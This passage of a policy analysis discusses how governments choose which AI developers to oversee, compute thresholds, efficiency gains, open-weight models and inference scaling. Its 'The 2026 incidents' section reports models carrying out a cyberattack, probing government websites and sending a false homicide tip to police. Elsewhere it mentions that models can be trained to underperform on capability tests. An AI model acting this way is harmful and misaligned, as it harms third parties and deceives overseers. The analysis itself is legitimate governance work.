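| White House accord, September 2026 | 6 | All except Microsoft and Amazon | Nvidia |

### How closely the contacts follow the chips

The signatories of the Trump AI accord most closely match a list based on chip access. They are the five developers in Epoch AI's database of chip users, plus Nvidia, which designs most of the chips. The match is partly a coincidence, because it depended on who was willing to sign. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposed the accord at a state dinner and then drafted it, and that Microsoft and Amazon attended but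 did not sign.

The July 2023 list includes six of the seven organisations that had the most compute at the end of 2025. The seventh, xAI, did not have its first large cluster until September 2024.

These matches don't show that officials were looking at chips, because the companies with the most chips also tend to have the best models, the most money and the most famous names. The useful cases are companies that have many chips but no well-known models, or the reverse. CoreWeave, Oracle and Tesla all have enough chips for a 10^26 FLOP run but don't appear in the table, while Mistral, Cohere and Zhipu do. Training Mistral's largest model with a published estimate would need only a fifth of the minimum cluster for a 10^26 FLOP run. Governments have mostly approached companies known for their models, and those companies usually had the chips too.

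The list of companies approached about electricity matched chip ownership more closely. In March 2026 seven companies pledged that their new data centres would not raise household power bills. The White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026) names Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The list includes all five hyperscalers but not Anthropic, which rents nearly all its chips.

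Other organisations with enough chips for a 10^26 FLOP run, including Reflection AI and Huawei, are also missing from the published lists. So are ByteDance and Alibaba, which tried to buy enough chips for many such runs. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the 16 at Seoul. Some of the missing companies may still have heard from a government, since the recipients of the EU's requests are mostly secret. A company can also be missing from a list because it refused to sign, even though a government contacted it. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were all in touch with the governments whose documents they declined to sign.

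At the other extreme, governments have approached many companies with no known cluster of frontier size. These include Adobe, Salesforce and Palantir, which mainly sell software, and Scale AI, which supplies training data. It is less surprising that small European companies signed the EU code, because its chapters on transparency and copyright are open to all developers of general-purpose models. The Commission says the chapter on safety is relevant only to "the small number" of companies with the most advanced models.

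### The reasons governments gave

None of the announcements gives access to chips as the reason for choosing a company. Compute matters indirectly in the EU, through the 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, says companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions in August 2026. Biden's revoked order also based a reporting duty on compute, but it set the duty in advance and did not name companies.

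Governments have most often approached companies because of the quality of their models. The White House described the four companies it met in May 2023 as "at the forefront of AI innovation". By 2026 officials were responding to particular models. An *Economist* editorial republished by the Hindustan Times says that the US government had been improvising rules to control access to Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's Sol, because the newest models could help to hack critical infrastructure or make biological weapons.

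The UK government called its 16 Seoul signatories "the most significant AI technology companies around the world" and noted that they included US and Chinese companies. Geography probably helps explain why they also included G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Naver and Samsung from South Korea, which co-hosted the summit.

An earlier FTC inquiry, in 2024, studied how Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, might affect competition (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). These partnerships link chip owners to chip users, so a regulator concerned with compute would have chosen the same companies. The 2026 investigation is about risks to consumers.

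The EU's copyright requests went to developers that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had left some developers out of the safety requests because it was already in close dialogue with them. A formal request can therefore be a sign that a company had less contact with the regulator than its rivals did.

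### The 2026 incidents

The strongest evidence for concentrating on the largest developers is their models' behaviour in 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September it disclosed that its models had unexpectedly interacted with US government websites, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. Engadget describes this as hacking, but OpenAI said the models had reached only public information and had not compromised the systems. Engadget also reports that Anthropic's models tried to get into government sites and that one sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) also lists Meta among the companies whose models were involved in hacking incidents.

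OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were three of the four largest users of compute at the end of 2025, so a regulator that had worked down the list of chip users would have been watching the right companies. Several of the incidents happened during testing, before customers had the models, so a regulator that waited for a product launch would have been too late for those.

But incidents are a biased sample. The largest developers run the most agents, so they would have the most incidents even if their models were no more dangerous than anyone else's. They also face more scrutiny from journalists and have legal duties to report. A small developer whose agent broke into a server might not notice, or might say nothing. Showing that large developers are riskier for their size would require comparing the number of incidents with the amount of agent activity, and no public figures allow that.

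The incidents also show that putting a company on a list achieves little by itself. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all promised in 2023 to test their models before release, and all three signed the Seoul commitments. Governments had identified the right companies three years before the incidents but had not secured enough control over what happened inside them.

### The case for a short list

Supporters of a short list argue that few companies can afford frontier training runs. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) concludes that international governance can focus on five to ten companies. Each company would do only one or two such runs a year, so a regulator could examine every run closely.

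Belfield also compares AI chips with nuclear material. Each item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three. That is a good reason to control the chip supply, but the number of suppliers doesn't determine how many developers to watch, because three suppliers can serve hundreds of customers.

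Belfield accepts that his argument weakens if progress comes from better algorithms instead of more compute, or if developers learn to train models across scattered sites. GPT-5 probably needed less training compute than GPT-4.5, which already casts some doubt on the assumption that progress depends on more compute. But the companies with the most chips still make most of the leading models.

Staff numbers are a more practical reason to keep the list short. Before its enforcement powers began, the Commission's AI Office had 140 staff, of whom 40 worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Split equally, those 40 would provide nearly six officials for each of the seven organisations with the most compute, but little more than one for each of the 30 or more companies that received requests in August. An official who follows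 one company for years learns how it trains its models and whom to call during an incident. A regulator can hire more people in the long run, and a shortage of staff is a poor reason to ignore a dangerous company, but people who can evaluate frontier models are scarce, so a regulator still has to decide where to send them first.

### The case against a short list

A regulator that talks to only a few companies may end up letting them write the rules. The accord is the clearest example, since the head of one signatory drafted it and President Trump described the approach as "self-policing". OpenAI, Google and Microsoft joined an EU task force of companies that signed the code of practice, which coordinates on guidance (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice*). Companies that sign the code can expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines (Bertuzzi, 2025,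 *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). In September 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called for industry-led safety standards developed alongside government oversight (Borak, 2026, *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*).

Defenders of close contact reply that the companies have knowledge officials need, that the AI Office chairs the EU task force, and that small firms can join it by signing the code. This reply is stronger in Europe, where the duties come from a law that the companies can't amend, than in the United States, where the accord has no legal force. At a meeting on 3 December, the accord's six signatories agreed to hire outside auditors, whom they will choose themselves, by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met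 with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller developers were unhappy with the framework discussed on 4 August. If a small developer grows, it may have to follow rules that it has never seen and that its largest competitors helped to shape. Publishing the framework would solve much of this problem without adding anyone to the list of close contacts.

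Foreign developers are harder to deal with. All six signatories of the accord are American companies, although *The Economist* considers both American and Chinese models to be ahead of everyone else's. According to the same editorial, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks the rest of the world would sign up to an American system. China seems the least likely to do so. The EU has more influence over Chinese developers because it can question any company that sells its models in Europe, and it has used that power. A US regulator could ask its European counterparts to share what they learn, within the limits of confidentiality.

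Lists of these companies go out of date mostly at the lower end. The top of the 2023 list has barely changed, but Inflection is on none of the lists from 2025 or 2026, and xAI went from having no large cluster to 615,000 H100e in less than a year and a half. Updating the lower end often would deal with most of this.

### A graded practice

The arguments on both sides are easier to reconcile if a regulator doesn't treat every company on its list alike. It could keep close contact with the leading users of compute, do a yearly review of the organisations that could catch up, and ask chip owners only to register.

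| Level | Who | What the regulator does |
|---|---|---|
| Close contact | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI, Microsoft, Amazon | Named officials for each company, testing before release, reports of incidents and planned training runs, the same written questions to all every year |
| Yearly review | Organisations with at least 37,000 H100e, or contracts for that many: Tesla, Reflection AI, Huawei, and large Chinese developers as evidence appears | Checks chips, new leases, staff and best models, and meets the company if any of these has changed sharply |
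| Registration | Owners of at least 10,000 H100e, such as Oracle, CoreWeave and smaller neoclouds | Records the owner, the sites and the largest tenants |

An office with 40 safety specialists could run this system. Assigning four officials to each company at the top level would take 28 people. The chips with no identified owner could add at most about 90 organisations to review, though the real number would be far smaller because many of those chips are in clusters too small to qualify. At one month of an official's time each, 90 reviews would take seven or eight people, leaving four or five for the register.

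Legal powers matter as much as staff. The UK's experience in 2024 shows that companies can be slow to grant access they have promised voluntarily. Regulators should also send written questions to companies they already talk to every week. The Commission saved effort by leaving some of them out, but informal conversations leave no record for officials to compare with other companies' answers, and companies risk no fine for misleading officials in them.

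*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a similar top level, modelled on the stricter rules for banks whose failure would threaten the financial system. Laboratories would qualify because of their capabilities, their compute or how much other businesses depend on them, and small and open-source projects would not face heavy duties. To decide how closely to watch each model, Mehta multiplies its training compute by two scores between 0 and 1, one for how independently it can act and one for how widely it is used. A model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP that scores 0.2 and 0.1 comes to 10^25. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP that scores 0.8 and 0.5 comes to 2 × 10^25, so it would be watched more closely despite using a tenth of the compute. The scores would be rough estimates, and companies would have an incentive to argue for lower ones.

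Mehta also points out that the US government tightened its rules for designating important financial firms in 2023 and proposed partly reversing them in 2026. An AI list that depended on officials' discretion could change just as easily with each administration. Publishing numerical criteria for each level, and the reason for every exception, would make it harder to change the list quietly and would let small developers see what would move them to a higher level.

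A yearly review is usually frequent enough, because companies tend to order chips more than a year ahead. But a yearly review could have missed Anthropic's sudden deal for Colossus 1. Chip owners could therefore report any new lease of 37,000 H100e or more when they sign it, and the regulator could move the tenant up a level without waiting for the next review.

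## When chip access is a poor guide to risk

Watching the organisations with the most chips makes sense only if those organisations could also do the most serious harm. Chips limit the size of a training run, the size of the run affects what the model can do, and the model's abilities affect the harm it could cause. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*, but they accept that none of these relationships is exact and call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. The link between chips and risk also changes over time, because developers learn to get the same capability from fewer chips and people with few chips can use models that others trained.

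### How fast the chip requirement falls

Algorithmic efficiency is how much performance a developer gets from a given amount of compute. If it improves by a factor of g each year, then:

chips needed after t years = chips needed today ÷ g^t

Suppose that training a system with a given capability takes a cluster of 184,000 H100e today, the minimum for a run the size of Grok 4's. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the same capability will take about 61,000 H100e after one year and 20,000 after two. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the capability will take about 31,000 after one year and 5,000 after two.

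Estimates of g vary widely. Kembery cites a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, fell 44-fold in seven years. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites later work that found faster progress in image classification over the decade to 2022. For language models, Kembery relies on Ho and colleagues (2024), who estimate that the compute needed halves every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 13 months. The table converts each estimate into chips.

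| Estimate | Compute needed halves every | Improvement per year | H100e after one year | H100e after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 16 months | 1.7× | 109,000 | 65,000 |
| Image classifiers, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 2.5× | 73,000 | 29,000 |
| Language models, slow end | 13 months | 1.9× | 97,000 | 51,000 |
| Language models, central estimate | 8.4 months | 2.7× | 68,000 | 25,000 |
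| Language models, fast end | 5.3 months | 4.8× | 38,000 | 8,000 |
| Illustration, threefold | 7.6 months | 3× | 61,000 | 20,000 |
| Illustration, sixfold | 4.6 months | 6× | 31,000 | 5,000 |

The slow and fast ends of the estimate for language models differ more than sixfold after two years. The estimate is also from 2024, before reinforcement learning changed how developers train models. The main reason to consider a rate as high as sixfold is Epoch AI's estimate that the newer methods cut the pre-training compute needed for the same performance about tenfold. But that may have been a single large saving rather than one that recurs every year.

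Followers may also improve more slowly than leaders. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. When developers keep new methods secret, others learn them through leaks, from staff who change jobs, or by having the same idea themselves.

The cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls faster than the number of H100e needed, because chips get cheaper too. Pilz and colleagues report that an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 cost $5 in 2021. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to have matched it for a tenth of the price.

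### How the list gets longer

Seven organisations have enough chips to match Grok 4's training compute in 90 days. More could probably match its capabilities, because training methods have improved since its release in 2025. The table starts from a requirement of 184,000 H100e today and assumes that efficiency improves threefold a year. It also assumes that the world's stock of running chips keeps growing threefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, but that the listed organisations' fleets stay at their current size.

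| | Today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100e needed | 184,000 | 61,000 | 20,000 |
| Organisations on the candidate-actor list with enough | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| Clusters of that size in the 3.4 million H100e with no clear owner | 18 | 55 | 160 |
| Running chips worldwide (H100e) | 16 million | 48 million | 144 million |
| Most runs those chips could support at once | 87 | 780 | 7,000 |
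| Rent for 90 days at $2 an hour | $800 million | $260 million | $90 million |

Tesla and Huawei qualify after one year, and Reflection AI and the US government after two. At sixfold a year, all four would qualify within a year. Growing fleets would shorten the wait further. An organisation that triples its fleet every year needs about 2,300 H100e today to qualify in two years.

The cost of renting chips is more informative than the number of possible training runs, which is only an upper limit. In two years, $100 million could be enough to rent the chips to train a model as good as Grok 4, though the bill would be about $200 million at the $4.50 per chip-hour that Google pays SpaceX. Hundreds of AI start-ups have already raised $100 million, but they would still need researchers and data, and most of them have other plans for their money.

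### The access effect and the performance effect

Falling requirements help large developers as well as small ones. As a given level of performance gets cheaper, more actors can reach it (the access effect), and every actor can reach a higher level for the same money (the performance effect). This distinction comes from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), which drew it for training data. Pilz and colleagues applied it to money spent on compute.

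OpenAI has 1.74 million H100e, 87 times as many as a start-up with 20,000. If training efficiency triples each year, the start-up could train a model as good as Grok 4 after two years without buying a chip. OpenAI's existing chips would also be nine times as effective, so the ratio would still be 87 to 1. If OpenAI's fleet also kept quadrupling each year, as it did in 2024 and 2025, the ratio would be about 1,400 to 1. The gap in what the models can do would be smaller than that, because each extra chip improves a model less than the one before.

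Pilz and colleagues infer that the largest investors in compute will usually be the first to find new capabilities, including dangerous ones. Other actors will get them later, and governments can use the time in between to prepare. How much time they have depends on g. At the fast end of the range for language models, the requirement would fall from 184,000 H100e to 37,000 in about a year. At the slow end, this would take two and a half years.

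A developer's lead from having more chips disappears when better performance stops being useful. Programs that recognise handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, so a developer with a thousand times more chips gains almost nothing. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. Ceilings matter for safety because a large developer may be able to use a better model to defend against weaker ones, for example by finding software flaws before attackers do. Near a ceiling, the defender has no better model to use. Even without a ceiling, defence may be much harder than attack in some fields. A very good model for predicting protein structures may not quickly find a cure for a toxin designed with a slightly worse one.

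### Starting from somebody else's model

The access effect still assumes that each actor trains its own model. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year, a group with 5,000 H100e would have to wait more than three years to train a model as good as Grok 4. It could probably download one much sooner.

Open-weight models have trailed closed ones by very different lengths of time. Meta released Llama 3.1-405B, trained with nearly twice GPT-4's estimated compute, 16 months after GPT-4 came out. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, about four months after OpenAI first showed o1. Both cases are too old to be a good guide to the lag in 2026. A regulator can measure the lag by choosing a test that matters, such as one for hacking skills, and counting the months between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach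 a given score.

Running a downloaded model takes few chips. Llama 3.1-405B takes up about 405 gigabytes of memory when stored as 8-bit numbers, so it fits in one server of eight H100s. Pilz and colleagues stress that releasing a model's parameters is irreversible, because the developer can no longer add safeguards or cut off a user.

Users can also improve a downloaded model cheaply through fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on chosen examples. *Training Compute Thresholds* puts the usual compute for this at about 1 per cent of that used for pre-training, and the highest known figure for a large model at about 14 per cent. For Llama 3.1-405B, 1 per cent would take 140 H100e for 90 days and cost about $600,000 to rent. The paper also cites estimates that fine-tuning and other improvements after pre-training can help a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20.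 For Llama 3.1-405B, that would be equivalent to training with 1.9 × 10^26 to 7.6 × 10^26 FLOP, a range that includes Grok 4. A user would gain less than this, because Meta had already made some of these improvements before releasing the model.

Fine-tuning can make a model more dangerous without making it more capable. Ansari (2026) concludes in *Beyond Training* that fine-tuning can remove a model's built-in safeguards, although checks run by the platform hosting it can remain in place.

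In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the output of a stronger one. Kembery's example is Microsoft's Phi series, which learnt partly from textbook-style questions written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The models matched or beat rivals from Google and Meta that had about twice as many parameters. Ansari warned in an earlier paper that distillation could keep a capable model below the legal thresholds.

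*Training Compute Thresholds* quotes a recital, part of the EU AI Act's explanatory text, that is meant to limit this gap by counting the compute used to generate synthetic data towards the total. But generating data takes little compute compared with training the model that generates it. Running a model takes about a third as much arithmetic per token as training it, so Llama 3.1-405B could write a trillion tokens with about 2 per cent of the compute Meta used to train it.

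Counting chips still gives some warning of distillation, because someone must first train the stronger model. That model's developer can also look for customers who collect unusually large amounts of output, unless the model is open-weight and the people copying it run it themselves.

### Spending the compute when the model runs

A model can often do better on a hard problem if it uses more compute while answering, for example by reasoning for longer or by making many attempts and keeping the best. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, reports research suggesting that ten times more compute at this stage often helps as much as three to ten times more pre-training compute. He turns this into a rule of thumb, measured in factors of ten:

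effective training compute = pre-training compute + 0.7 × extra compute when running

Llama 3.1-405B would need a 13-fold increase in effective training compute to match Grok 4. By Ord's rule, using about 40 times the normal compute on each answer would have the same effect, though the research behind the rule is consistent with anything from 13 to about 170 times. An ordinary customer would not pay for that much compute on every question, but someone who cares about a handful of problems can afford it.

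Chip access is a poorer guide to risk when extra compute adds little capability. Ord notes that many methods reach a plateau beyond which more compute does not help, though OpenAI's o3 made use of 10,000 times as much as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model at the time. Extra compute helps most when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. It therefore helps with some hacking tasks, where an attacker can see whether a break-in worked, but less with planning a laboratory experiment that takes weeks to test.

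Training thresholds don't count the compute used to run a model. Ansari's *Beyond Training* compares the EU AI Act, Biden's revoked order and the UK's voluntary practice, and finds that none of them attaches a duty to that compute. Ord thinks legislators would struggle to add one, because the law would then depend on how people use a model as well as how its developer trained it.

Heavy use of compute at this stage also makes chips more important for using a model widely. The chips that trained a frontier model can usually run a very large number of copies of it, which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put in the millions. If each copy needs 100 times more compute to do its best work, the same chips can run only 1 per cent as many. A thief who stole the parameters, or a group that downloaded an open-weight model, would have the full capability, but with few chips could use it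 on only a few tasks at a time. A count of all of an organisation's chips, including those it uses to serve customers, is therefore a reasonable guide to how widely it could apply a dangerous capability.

### Small models for biology

Some dangerous tools may never need a frontier-sized cluster. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, according to Pilz and colleagues. At the 35 per cent utilisation in the worked example, a single H100 could do that much computation in just over three days. Related tools could help design biological weapons.

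Biden's order set a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Reaching it takes only 37 H100e for 90 days, which many universities and companies could manage. Heim and Koessler doubt that compute thresholds suit these tools, because data quality matters much more to their performance than compute does and there is little evidence that more compute improves them. A regulator worried about biological design would do better to list the tools and the laboratories that build them.

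### Hooker's criticism and the reply

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), which calls them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She points to small models that outperform much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B beat Falcon 180B on a public leaderboard, although Falcon had more than 20 times as many parameters, and Cohere's Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM, which had 176 billion. She attributes this to better data and training methods, and argues that legislators never justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP over any other number.

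Hooker also argues that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. Some harms, such as toxic text and the leaking of private training data, get worse in larger models, but they already occur in models far below the thresholds. She would replace the fixed threshold with one that adjusts automatically to cover a set percentile of each year's models, and combine compute with other measures in an index of risk. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* makes similar recommendations to policymakers. Cohere develops models, so it has an interest in the question.

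Heim and Koessler answer that Hooker misjudges what thresholds are for. They argue that compute should only be a first filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny, and that capability tests should then decide which safeguards each model needs. They prefer compute as the filter because a developer knows the figure before training starts, it costs little to calculate, and a cloud company can check it without seeing the model. Capability tests come later, cost more, and are easier to manipulate. A company could train a model to do badly on them, whereas a developer that cuts its compute to stay under a threshold will normally get a worse model. Heim and Koessler also argue that most rules on AI, including those on discrimination and copyright, should not depend on compute.

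The two sides disagree less about principle than about how soon the filter will stop working. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports Hooker on several points. GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, the largest runs have not always produced the best models, and the compute used after pre-training is now too large to leave out. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* says that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. That was a fair description of the GPT-4 era, but it is no longer reliable for individual models.

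The evidence also supports Heim and Koessler's prediction that improvements after pre-training would not let a model skip several generations of growth in compute. At the old GPT pace of a hundredfold increase per generation, a tenfold saving is worth only about half a generation. Well-resourced companies also made some of the best small models Hooker cites, including Llama 3 8B and Google's Gemma. A list of organisations with many chips would include Meta and Google however small their best models became, while a threshold for individual models could miss those models.

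When a compute threshold serves as a first filter, capability tests can clear a harmless model that crossed it, but even better tests can't catch a dangerous model below it, because nobody has a duty to test that model. The number of such models grows as the compute needed for training falls and as developers use more compute at run time. The EU can partly correct for this because the Commission may designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, while the compute thresholds in the US state laws have no such exception.

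Lowering the threshold would catch some of these models but cover many more harmless ones. If efficiency improved threefold a year, the US threshold would have to fall from 10^26 FLOP to about 10^25 in two years to keep covering the same capability. Kumar and Manning forecast about twice as many models above the lower threshold as above the higher one at the end of 2028, so the change would roughly double the regulator's work. Heim and Koessler recognise the dilemma and leave the choice to regulators, who might reasonably raise the threshold instead if society gets better at coping with a given capability. Hooker's percentile would keep the workload steady, but it would cover the same share of models however many of them were dangerous.

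Regulators can keep a fixed threshold for notification and cover smaller models through a second criterion, such as the one-year gap that Brundage and colleagues use to define the frontier. They could also test the most popular open-weight models, whoever trained them, because anyone can download them and the developer doesn't have to cooperate.

### Which risks stay with the largest developers

Organisations with very large chip fleets will probably still be the first to develop new capabilities. A new capability may come from a modest final training run, but finding the method takes many experiments, and most research compute goes to work other than final runs.

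AI systems that carry out AI research are also likely to stay concentrated among a few companies, because they need chips both to run the AI researchers and to run their experiments. A developer with a hundredth of the leader's chips could run about a hundredth as many copies of an equally good model. Ord describes one way such research could speed up, based on AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the game Go. The model played 25,000 games against itself, using a search that ran the model thousands of times. DeepMind then trained the model to predict the moves the search chose, and repeated the process with the improved version. Ord thinks language-model developers could try something similar and that it might lead to explosive growth in capability. Every round uses a great deal of compute, which favours the same few companies.

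Research of this kind could also make capabilities spread faster. Kembery describes a "slipstream effect", in which powerful models find more efficient training methods that reduce the compute everyone else needs. A sudden improvement in efficiency at one large developer would then be an early warning that more organisations will soon be able to train frontier systems.

| Risk | Who could cause it | Is chip access a good guide? |
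|---|---|---|
| A dangerous capability that no model has had before | Developers that can afford many experiments and large runs | Yes |
| AI systems that speed up AI research | Developers that can run many copies as well as experiments | Yes |
| Harm that needs very many copies at once | Anyone who owns or rents a large fleet | Yes, if the count includes chips used to run models |
| Misuse of a capability that open-weight models already have | Anyone who can download and fine-tune a model | No |
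| Misuse of specialised biological tools | Small laboratories and companies | No |
| Toxic text, bias and leaks of private data | Anyone who puts a model into use | No |

Governments have to look beyond the developers to address the risks that spread. Pilz and colleagues suggest controls on laboratory equipment and checks on orders for synthetic DNA, which would stop some attackers whatever model they used. They also recommend that leading developers tell governments about dangerous capabilities early, so officials can prepare before other actors catch up.

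A regulator in close contact with those developers can also ask which models they plan to release with open weights and what tests showed about each model after fine-tuning.
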